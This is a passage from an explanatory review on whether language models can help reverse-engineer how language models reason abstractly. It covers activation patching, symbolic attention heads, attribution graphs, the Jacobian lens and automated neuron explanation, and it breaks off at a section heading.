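# Using language models to work out how language models reason abstractly

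## What is the proposal, and why might it work?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Such models also solve abstract reasoning problems, in which they find a rule from a few examples and apply it to new words, numbers or invented symbols. Nobody wrote the procedure they follow. People design how a model learns but do not choose what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues remark in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of efforts to find out what models have learned.

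Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the procedure a trained network uses by reverse-engineering its computation. This is slow work for skilled people, and one proposal for speeding it up is to give part of it to language models. A model might serve as an investigator, which forms and tests hypotheses about a network, or as a witness, which reports on its own internal states. The network under study is called the target model and the one that writes the explanation is called the explainer model, though the same model can fill both roles.

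Two different arguments support the proposal, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Stating them properly takes a little vocabulary.

### What a transformer computes

Nearly all the language models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite the vector at a position; it adds to it. The result is a running total at each position, which every later layer can read, and researchers call it the residual stream. If h is the stream before a standard layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

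h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

and after the last layer the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

The attention part consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and the earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the values to the stream in those proportions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already at each position separately. The numbers the network computes while processing an input are its activations. Since every component only adds to the stream, researchers can break the total into each component's contribution, which makes a transformer easier to dissect.

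What do the numbers stand for? An obvious guess is that each single unit, or neuron, stands for one thing. That guess mostly fails, because many neurons respond to several concepts that have nothing to do with each other. A common hypothesis is that the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. Researchers therefore look for features: a feature is a direction, or some other structure in the activations, that goes with a recognisable concept and that shifts the model's behaviour accordingly when someone strengthens or weakens it. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation h as a few active features z out of a very large dictionary. Its training minimises

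‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D(z) is the activation rebuilt from the features. The left-hand term punishes bad reconstruction and the right-hand term punishes the use of many features at once.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out one task. The standard small example is continuing the sequence A B C A B. A model that has picked up the pattern should predict C, whatever the three tokens are, so this is a simple case of abstract reasoning. Barez and colleagues report that Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 how a transformer with two layers and no MLPs does it. A head in the lower layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the stream at C also contains "B came before". A head in the upper layer, called the induction head, matches the final B against that record and so attends to C. Larger models have more complicated versions of this circuit.

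That is a causal claim, which activation patching can test. The experimenter runs the model on A B C A B and then on an altered sequence, A D C A B, in which B has no earlier occurrence and C is no longer the natural continuation. A third, hybrid run uses the original sequence but replaces the lower head's output at the position of C with its output from the altered run. Everything downstream proceeds normally. Suppose the score of C exceeds the score of A by 6 in the original run, 1 in the altered run and 2 in the hybrid run. The swap has then removed 4 of the 5 points that separate the two sequences, which is good evidence that the head carries the information. As a control, a careful experimenter also swaps the output of an unrelated head and checks that the lead stays near 6.

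The experiment shows that this head matters here, but not what it does. The head could be copying the previous token or the second token of the input, since the result fits both. To tell these apart, someone has to think of adding a few tokens to the front of the input. A null result would also be ambiguous, because networks often contain several routes to the same output and another head may take over. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour's variance.

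### Where the hours go

Running a patching experiment takes a computer very little time, and programs already automate the search for the components that matter. One method removes connections from the network one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. A faster one estimates the importance of all connections at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. But these programs return only a list of heads and layers. A person still has to look at the inputs that activate each component, guess what it does, think of an input that might disprove the guess, and start again if it does.

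Better tools have in some ways given researchers more to analyze. Sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of features from a single production model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which is more than any team can read through. An attribution graph, which maps how features influenced one another in producing one output, can have so many nodes and connections that researchers must prune and group them to understand it. Most of these methods also trace the computation behind a single token, while a model that reasons at length produces thousands.

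The automated approach rests on the natural assumption that human labour is the bottleneck. Barez and colleagues explicitly call this an assumption, and it could be wrong. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, Barez concedes that people cannot interpret and act on every feature an autoencoder finds, and that the field may have to rethink its basic units. If those units are the problem, automation would mainly produce many descriptions of the wrong objects.

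### The argument from skill

The better-known argument for using language models in this work treats interpretability as one more job that calls for reasoning. Nobody seems to have set it out as a list of premises, but it comes to this:

1. Language models can find a rule in examples and apply it to new cases.
2. Interpreting a network takes the same abilities: spotting what a set of inputs has in common, proposing a rule, and designing controls that would expose a wrong one.
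3. Checking a proposed explanation costs much less than finding it.
4. The labour of finding and testing explanations is what holds the field back.
5. So language models can speed up the field, while people keep control of the results by checking them.

The claim that models reason abstractly is only about their behaviour here. The argument does not depend on whether they reason as people do.

Interpretability plausibly takes the same abilities as solving abstract reasoning puzzles, as an example from Barez illustrates. He imagines a medical model in which a neuron becomes active for a patient aged 72. The neuron may detect old age, risk factors, or any number above 50. To find out, an investigator would construct a young patient with many risk factors and an old one with few, see which of them activates the neuron, and discard the hypotheses that fail, while allowing for conjunctions such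 as "old and at high risk". This is very close to an abstract reasoning puzzle, except that the solver can ask for more examples. Some systems already work this way. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes competing hypotheses about a feature and tests them with prompts written for the purpose.

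The comparison with puzzles has limits, because a puzzle's author has put a rule there for someone to find. A network may use concepts that people have no words for, and then even the cleverest explainer could not state a good rule in English. The explainer may also have read the answer somewhere. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports signs of this in an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, for at least one of its tasks.

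The premise about checking is clearest in mathematics. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its whole case on this premise. It points out that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, yet a program of about 300 lines can check any given proof in time proportional to the proof's length. People don't need to trust whoever found the proof, or even understand it. If explanations of networks were like this, people could accept them regardless of the explainer's ability or honesty.

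This is true only when the explanation is code with a formal specification. An explanation in ordinary language has no proof checker, so it has to be tested with experiments like those described above. One well-chosen input can quickly refute "this neuron detects old age", but no number of inputs can prove it, because each test rules out only the alternatives that somebody thought of. Thinking of alternatives is most of the work that the proposal was meant to save. The premise therefore holds for rejecting bad explanations and is much weaker for confirming good ones. Being able to reject bad explanations quickly still makes it useful to have a model generate many candidates, provided that everyone distinguishes the explanations that have survived testing from those that have been shown to be correct.

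### The argument from access

The other argument has nothing to do with how clever the explainer is. It says that a model is in a special position with respect to itself:

1. While a model computes an answer, its activations carry information about how it is doing so, such as intermediate results or plans.
2. The later layers of the same model already use that information.
3. With the right prompting or training, the model can therefore put the information into words more accurately than an outsider could infer it.

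Researchers call this supposed advantage privileged access. Barez and colleagues define it as the hypothesis that a model can access internal variables and intermediate steps that nobody can reliably recover from its outward behaviour. People have long wanted machines that can explain themselves. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, could explain its decisions well because it followed explicit rules and only had to display the ones it had applied. A transformer has sums of vectors instead of a list of rules, and researchers hope that training can connect those sums to words that describe them.

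If the argument from access is right, even a mediocre model might be the best available expert on itself. If it is wrong, the argument from skill is unaffected. So far, some tests have supported privileged access and others have not, and the survey concludes that it is possible for some tasks but unreliable in general.

### The gap in both

People can do something well without knowing how they do it. Most people speak their native language without being able to state its grammar, and those who try often get it wrong. The last step of the argument from access has the same problem. If the later layers use a piece of information, that information shapes the next token, but this does not show that it can also shape a truthful sentence about the computation. A model trained on millions of human explanations can produce a convincing explanation of its own without basing it on its activations.

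In the argument from skill, a model's success at abstract reasoning puzzles is only some evidence that it could do the scientific work of studying a network from the outside. It doesn't show that the model can explain how puzzles get solved, though the two are easy to confuse because the argument's first premise and the conclusion people want to draw both concern abstract reasoning. Experiments are needed to find out whether the skill carries over from solving puzzles on coloured grids to studying attention heads.

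Tegmark and Omohundro observe that human brains are inscrutable too, yet scientists can write down in symbols how brains perform certain tasks, such as predicting how objects move under gravity. Because humans are the only species that does this at all well, they worry that a machine may need human-level general intelligence before it can turn its own skills into code, which might be too late for safety.

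The equations of motion in Tegmark and Omohundro's example predict where a ball will land, but they don't describe what goes on in the head of someone catching it. A physicist who writes them down has supplied a different procedure that does the same job. That is enough for Tegmark and Omohundro, who want code to run in place of the network. Anyone who wants to know what the network itself is doing has to judge an explanation by its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches the computation that actually produced the behaviour.

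### Who explains whom

It matters a lot which model does the explaining. When a model explains itself, the only special reason to listen is that it may have access to its own reasoning, and this is also the case where we should worry most that the explanation is a fluent invention. Self-explanation is practical because anyone can ask a follow-up question in an ordinary chat window, without access to the model's internals.

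Alternatively, researchers make a copy of the target and train it to describe the target's activations. These activation verbalisers are technically separate models, since training has changed them, but Barez and colleagues note that starting from a copy usually works better than starting from another model. They take this as indirect support for privileged access. But the copy may simply have less to learn, because it already represents information the way the target does. That would make it good at translating activations without giving it any insight into itself.

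In the remaining case, the explainer is a different model, so the argument from skill is the only one that applies. Much of the published work is of this kind, and in much of it a strong model explains a far weaker one. In OpenAI's 2023 study, for instance, GPT-4 wrote descriptions of neurons in GPT-2, a model four years older. A good result there shows that a capable reasoner can study a simple network, but not whether a model has self-knowledge or can explain a model as capable as itself. The last question is the one that matters for the most capable system of the day, because no stronger model exists to study it.

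### Where the idea comes from

The proposal emerged in several places at about the same time and seems to have no single founding text. Tegmark and Omohundro arrived at it in 2023 from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. They wanted powerful AI systems to run only code that comes with a proof of its safety, but neural networks are far too messy for such proofs. They therefore proposed that a network should discover the algorithm and an AI should then extract it as code. Networks are good at learning because small continuous adjustments can improve them, but once the learning is over, ordinary software could do the same job.

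They considered two routes for the extraction, which correspond to the two arguments. In the first, which they called the introspective strategy, a model might express its own skill as code. In the second, which they called artificial neuroscience, another AI with full access to the trained network might work out what the network had learned. They complained that most interpretability work still relied on hand-crafted methods and asked for it to be automated. They also asked for a large collection of networks whose algorithms are known in advance, with sorting as a simple example, so that researchers could check the automated answers.

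Tegmark (2023) presented a first demonstration in *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk from December. He and Ziming Liu had trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to add binary numbers. An automated procedure then analyzed the network and wrote a Python program for what it had learned. A proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark called it a toy example, and the algorithm for addition was already well known. The proof also covers only the Python program, so it guarantees nothing about the network unless someone shows that the two always agree.

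Other researchers pursued the same idea more empirically. OpenAI published its neuron descriptions in 2023. Researchers at MIT published FIND, a benchmark for automatic descriptions of functions, that same year and MAIA, an agent that runs interpretability experiments, in 2024. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which cites both MIT works, extends the question to whole circuits, judging by its title.

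In an agenda published at Oxford in January 2026, Barez proposes combining these pieces into one system. In its running example, a family doctor asks why an AI adviser, the target model, recommended against surgery. An agent, itself a language model, turns the question into hypotheses about the target and chooses tools to test them. One of the tools is an "investigator", a language model trained to read the target's activations and answer questions about them. To train it, researchers would put the target into a known state and record its activations. For example, they could tell the target to answer as Harry Potter, then train the investigator to name that persona from the activations. Because they would know which properties they had trained the investigator on, they would also know roughly which of its answers to trust.

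Eight research questions follow the steps of such a query: generating hypotheses, locating the components responsible, testing what those components do, explaining the result in the doctor's terms, making a correction, verifying it, watching for hallucinations and checking that the correction lasts. The agenda departs most from earlier work in the correction step. If the doctor says that hair colour should play no part, the system sets "no" as the desired answer to "Is hair colour influencing the decision?" and adjusts the target's weights until the investigator gives that answer. Barez's guiding idea is that an explanation captured something real if it leads to a fix that works, so the outcome of such repairs can serve as the ground truth that interpretability has lacked.

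This is a better standard than plausibility, but part of the verification is asking the investigator again whether hair colour matters. The target has just been adjusted to make that same investigator answer "no", so we should expect a "no" whether or not hair colour has stopped mattering. Verification therefore has to rely on the other checks Barez lists, which test the target's actual recommendations on varied patients and look for proxies that bring the old behaviour back.

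A fix can also succeed by the system's own measure and still leave the model worse than before, as it would in one of the agenda's illustrations. A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The system traces the error to a neglected association between long flights and jet lag and proposes strengthening it. But long flights are a known risk for a blood clot in the lung, which can make people short of breath, and jet lag does not cause that symptom.

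Barez presents all this as a plan, with proposed experiments and baselines but no results yet. He lists several open problems, including that the full procedure may need too much computation for the largest models, that redundant pathways may survive a correction, and that verifying the faithfulness of an explanation "is itself hard".

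## What is known about how language models reason abstractly?

The argument from skill assumes that language models can find a rule in a few examples and apply it to new cases. In 2024 there were good reasons to doubt this. In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, Gendron, Bao and colleagues gave a range of models, including GPT-4, puzzles that required finding a rule but very little knowledge. In one puzzle, [8, 2, 9, 4, 1, 7] becomes [9, 4, 8, 2, 1, 7], while [9, 4] stays the same. The rule is to swap the first two numbers with the next two, if there are any. Other puzzles were originally pictures, including those from ARC, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. The team gave these to the models as arrays of integers. All the models did badly, and training and prompting techniques that had helped with other kinds of reasoning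 made little difference.

That verdict is out of date. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that this Anthropic model scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the current name of the 2019 benchmark. After a harder set of grids, ARC-AGI-2, the foundation moved to small interactive worlds whose rules the player must discover. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people can solve all of these worlds, but the best frontier model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7 per cent, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

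Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day. The two results differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, and the higher one from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. A score therefore measures the model and its harness together.

The premise that language models reason abstractly holds up well as a claim about their behaviour, but a model could get a high score on abstract puzzles in very different ways. It may recall similar puzzles from training, write out candidate rules and check each one, or represent the rule internally in some general form. Low scores are ambiguous too, because a model that fails on a puzzle presented as an array of integers may have trouble recognising the shapes rather than finding the rule. Researchers have had to use much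 simpler problems to learn which procedure a model uses.

### An ABA pattern, step by step

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used patterns of three tokens. The model sees two complete examples and has to finish a third:

iac, ilege, iac

ptest, yi, ptest

ks, ixe, ?

The rule is ABA, so the answer is "ks". In other problems the rule is ABB, and the last token repeats the second. Because the tokens are random, nothing the model has learned about "ks" and "ixe" will help. Psychologists have used such patterns to study rule learning in infants for the same reason. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, gave the right answer 95 per cent of the time.

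Yang and colleagues proposed that the model solves the problem in three stages, each carried out by its own kind of attention head.

In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads turn tokens into variables. At the third token of the first example, such a head compares "iac" with the two tokens before it and finds a match in first place. Many heads would now copy information about the matching token. This one mainly copies the place where it found the match:

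output = a₁ × (first place) + a₂ × (second place)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the attention weights on the first two tokens. The third token matches the first, so a₁ is much larger than a₂. The head's output for "ptest, yi, ptest" is nearly the same, although the tokens are entirely different. This shared output stands for the variable A. Under the ABB rule, the third token matches the second, and the output stands for B.

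Symbolic induction heads, in the intermediate layers, predict the next variable. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, they attend to the third item of each earlier example, which matches the position to be filled, and copy the variable stored there. The result indicates that an A comes next but does not yet specify "ks". These heads continue a sequence of variables, rather than a sequence of particular tokens as ordinary induction heads do.

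Finally, retrieval heads in the later layers turn the variable back into a token. They use A as a query, find the token that A stands for in the unfinished example, and copy it. Programmers would call A a pointer, because it refers to content stored somewhere else.

Retrieval works only if the model has already marked "ks" as the current A. Yang and colleagues assume this step happens and did not trace it themselves. They rely on other researchers' earlier finding that models tie an entity to its attributes by adding a shared tag to both vectors.

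### How good is the evidence?

Their main test is a clever form of activation patching. It uses two prompts that follow different rules but have the same correct answer:

| Run | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ABA | iac, ilege, iac | ptest, yi, ptest | ks, ixe | ks |
| Donor, ABB | ilege, iac, iac | yi, ptest, ptest | ixe, ks | ks |
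| Original with the donor's variables | iac, ilege, iac | ptest, yi, ptest | ks, ixe | ixe |

Suppose a head carries the token "ks". Replacing its output with the donor's should then change nothing, since the answer is "ks" in both prompts. If the head carries the variable, the hybrid run should apply the ABB rule to "ks, ixe" and answer "ixe", which is wrong for both of the original prompts. Yang and colleagues measured how far each swap moved the model in that direction:

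s = [L\*(ixe) − L\*(ks)] − [L(ixe) − L(ks)]

where L is a token's score in the original run and L\* its score in the hybrid run. The swaps had an effect in the early layers at the third item of each example, and in the intermediate layers at the end of the prompt, as the proposal predicts. To find the retrieval heads they used two prompts with the same rule but with "ks" and "ixe" exchanged in the last example, so that the token changed while the variable did not. This time the effect came in later layers.

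They also removed heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero, while in control runs they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same result. Finally, they trained a simple decoder to tell ABA from ABB using the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads. It was more than 98 per cent accurate on tokens it had not been trained on.

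The team tested 13 open models from four families and found all three kinds of head in every Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 model. The older GPT-2 models did badly at the task and had no clear symbol abstraction heads. The three stages also appeared when models completed letter-string analogies and verbal analogies such as antonyms. The particular heads differed, though, and for verbal analogies the heads' scores correlated weakly or even negatively with their scores on the other tasks. The order of the steps carries over between tasks, but someone who has found the heads for one task would have to search again for the next.

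Yang and colleagues take their results as evidence against the view that language models only reproduce the statistics of their training text. The evidence is strong for this task, because the decoder's success on new tokens would be hard to explain otherwise, but I would be more cautious about reasoning in general. It is less clear how closely the model resembles a symbolic program.

The attention heads' outputs still contain some information about the particular tokens, and Yang and colleagues don't determine whether the model carries out symbolic operations or only approximates them. People may also only approximate them, since the content of a problem affects human reasoning too.

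The main experiments also can't distinguish a head that records "an A comes next" from one that records "the rule here is ABA", because they use only two rules. The symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, which are compact representations of the task a prompt calls for. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.86, compared with 0.11 for ordinary induction heads. The model may therefore be recognising a familiar kind of task as much as computing with variables. Either way, its representation is abstract, because it applies to tokens the model has never seen in that pattern.

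### When the prompt supplies the rules

In the ABA task the model has to find the rule, whereas *A Implies B* (2024), by researchers at Purdue University and Google Research, studies problems where the prompt states the rules and the model has to pick one and apply it. In a typical problem, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". The prompt gives A and D as true and B as false, and the model has to work out whether C is true. After a few worked examples, the model writes a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, so its first token should be "A".

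In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters, the researchers traced this first token to 13 attention heads in four groups:

- Rule-locating heads work at the "C" in the question and attend to the "C" that ends the matching rule. One of them puts more than 85 per cent of its attention there.
- Mover heads carry the result to the position where the answer will begin.
- Fact-processing heads attend from that position to the relevant fact.
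- Decision heads attend to the variable that the answer should name.

To check whether these 13 heads were enough, the researchers let them run normally and forced every other head to produce the output it would have produced if the question had been about E. Although the correct answer to that question starts with "D", "A" kept 94 per cent of its usual lead over "D". When they also forced the fact-processing heads in this way, the lead shrank to 17 per cent, and when they forced the decision heads instead, "D" overtook "A".

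The 94 per cent result means that the 13 heads account for nearly all of the difference between answering one question and answering the other. The model needs more than these heads to solve the problem. The two prompts differ only in the letter they ask about, so a head that does the same thing for both questions produces much the same output in both runs, and the test cannot detect it. The MLPs also kept running throughout the test.

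Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B have similar groups of heads, though in the larger Gemma some fact-processing heads bypass the decision heads, and additional heads respond to "and" and "or". All three models do little with the rules until they reach the question. The researchers also trained small three-layer transformers on this task alone. These mix the steps together and start working out an answer earlier, but they are almost always right, while the large models solve only 70 to 86 per cent of the problems. Because the more accurate models here have the less orderly mechanism, there is good reason not to infer a model's mechanism from its score.

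### Mapping the steps without guessing them first

Yang and colleagues began with a hypothesis and looked for heads that fitted it, whereas attribution graphs are meant for cases where nobody has a hypothesis yet. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

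The first step is to train a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, calls it a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs instead of its own input. The version for Haiku has 30 million features.

The researchers then run a prompt through the original model and record its attention patterns, along with every gap between the substitute's output and the real one. They hold the attention patterns fixed and add the gaps back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret but which show how much the explanation is missing. With these things fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

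influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (total weight of the paths from s to t)

These influences are the edges of the graph. The researchers discard the features and edges that contribute little to the answer, label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group related ones by hand. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes an attempt to automate this interpretation for short factual prompts in a small model.

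One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to favour "Austin". Another path goes directly from Dallas to Austin. The model therefore reasons by combining the two facts and uses a remembered association at the same time.

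A graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step in the graph therefore corresponds to something the model uses.

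Here the model combines facts it has already learned and doesn't have to find a rule, so this isn't quite abstract reasoning. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, the graph also shows what information moved but not why a head attended where it did. In the ABA task, this would leave most of what matters unexplained, because the symbol abstraction heads work by comparing tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

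Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have since replicated and extended the method, and Neuronpedia, an interpretability research platform, hosts their work.

### Reading intermediate steps as words

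In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a less resource-intensive way to look for intermediate steps. The lens translates an activation into a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

To build the lens for layer ℓ, they calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream at one position would alter the stream in the final layer, at that position and all later ones. This set of sensitivities is a matrix called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

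J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last step, the matrix W_U that converts the stream into a score for each token:

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)

The averaging is essential because an activation's effect can vary with context. In a question about legs, an activation that stands for a spider may push the model towards "8". Across many contexts, though, its most consistent effect should be to make the model more likely to talk about spiders.

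Their best-known example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens finds it in the intermediate layers. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant". Each word has its own direction in the residual stream. They measured how much of each direction the activation contained, swapped the two amounts and left the rest alone:

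h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V holds the two directions, c the two amounts, and σ swaps them. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 two-step factual questions, swaps like this one produced the intended new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept works earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the direction for "spider" might already contain a bit of "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly. When Opus 4.5 was given the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 rising to the top in that order.

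The lens captures only a small part of each activation, and Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the rest could also redirect the model's answers. They built a separate representation of each intermediate concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied it in different ways. Lens directions made up only 10 to 15 per cent of each representation's variance, but swapping that part redirected the answer on 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the rest redirected the answer on 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the lens directions in later layers.

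The researchers call the part of the activations that the lens can read the J-space, and compare it to the "global workspace" that one theory in neuroscience proposes as the basis of conscious thought. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on this comparison. The results on reasoning don't depend on this comparison.

To test how Sonnet 4.5 performs without the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions dropped to almost zero, and performance on analogies fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on grammar judgements, sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely declined. The model could also still pick the odd one out of a set, which seems to require finding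 what the other items have in common. The results are therefore more mixed than Anthropic's summary for general readers suggests, which describes the model as having lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". Abstract reasoning may rely on several mechanisms, only some of which use the J-space.

The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" is easy to interpret. But a rule such as "the third item repeats the first" has no one-word name, so the lens might show only fragments of it even if the model represented it explicitly.

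### Long reasoning, newer models and the choice of a rule

These studies mainly explain what happens inside the network as it produces a single token or a short answer. Models that reason at length also write down intermediate results and read them back. In the experiment that removed the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 coped much better with school mathematics when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise hold internally. An account of long reasoning would have to explain how text from thousands of tokens earlier shapes the current step, which the circuits described above do not explain. *A Implies B* leaves even somewhat longer chains of logic to future work.

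The models studied are also behind the current frontier. The most detailed work on attention heads concerns open models from 2024, and the newest model in the Jacobian lens study is Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. None of these studies examines the internals of a model that does well on that test. Larger models may use the same mechanisms more reliably, or they may use different ones. The differences between the two Gemma models show that size can matter even within a family.

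The least understood step is how a model chooses a rule. In the list puzzle from Gendron and colleagues, the example in which [9, 4] stays the same fits the correct rule, but it also fits leaving every list alone and sorting from high to low. A solver has to consider these candidates and reject those that the other examples contradict. The ABA experiments don't require this, because the two examples determine which of two simple patterns applies. The logic problems don't require it either, because the question contains the variable to look for, so the model can find the right rule by matching a letter.

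The closest evidence concerns simpler choices. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to rhyme with "grab it", Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the new line began, and suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a line ending in "habit". Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a choice between repeating its last move and switching. The lens showed mainly the option that suited the previous outcome, and swapping the two options reversed the model's decision. These experiments show where a choice is represented and that it affects what the model does, but not how the model makes it. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not yet identified what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

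## Can a model say what the parts of another model do?

Testing what a component of a network does requires first a guess about its function. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to produce these guesses. It described all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL (48 layers of 6,400 each). The study was an early test of the argument from skill.

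### Explain, simulate, score

GPT-4 worked from text excerpts and neuron activations, without access to GPT-2's weights. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) reran the method and describe it in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The original team passed 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest activations and gave them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens, each followed by the neuron's activation at that token. GPT-4 replied with a short label, such as "days of the week" or "color-related words".

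A label can sound right and be wrong, and checking all 307,200 by hand was impractical. The team therefore gave each label to a simulator, also GPT-4, along with excerpts the explainer had not seen. The simulator predicted the neuron's activation at each token, with the label as its only information about the neuron. If the predictions were close to the real activations, the label must have contained the relevant information.

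Suppose a neuron with the label "days of the week" has activations of 0, 8, 0, 6 and 0 on the words "on Monday or Friday we", and the simulator predicts 1, 7, 0, 3 and 0. The score is the correlation between the two lists. With a for the true activations, s for the simulated ones and a bar for an average,

score = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²] = 43.2 / √(60.8 × 34.8) ≈ 0.94

Correlation depends on the pattern of the predictions but not their scale, so predictions of 0, 4, 0, 3 and 0 would have scored a perfect 1. It can also be high despite a large error. A simulator that missed Friday altogether and predicted 0, 8, 0, 0 and 0 would still have scored 0.75.

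Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no activity to predict. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, explain that the team therefore also scored labels on a mixture of random excerpts and the neuron's strongest ones. The notes also describe a stricter test, which puts the simulated activations back into GPT-2 and looks at what happens to its predictions:

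ablation score = 1 − (change in output with the simulated activations) / (change in output with the neuron's average activation)

A label scores 1 if the predictions stay the same, and 0 if the simulation preserves them no better than a constant would. This scoring takes a lot of computation, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

The results were poor. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, less than 1 per cent of the total, had labels scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. In layer 10 the average score was 0.147, even with the strongest excerpts included. Lee and colleagues got an average of 0.12 when they tried the method on 480 random neurons, with GPT-4 as the explainer and a cheaper simulator.

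People did better than GPT-4 both at explaining neurons and at simulating them from the explanations. Scores improved slowly with larger explainer models, but they fell sharply as the target models got larger. This is a problem for using the method on the most capable models.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the awkward list of tokens and numbers was the problem. They replaced it with ordinary text, followed by a list of the words that had activated the neuron most. This raised GPT-3.5's average on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 but made no significant difference to GPT-4.

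They then rated explanations themselves, without knowing which prompt had produced them. GPT-4's explanations from the original prompt got 4.4 out of 5, but in simulation they scored only about 0.23 on the same kind of neuron. Part of the gap may come from the cheaper simulator. The raters also judged each explanation against a display of the neuron's activations, where an explanation that fits the striking examples looks convincing.

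### From neurons to features

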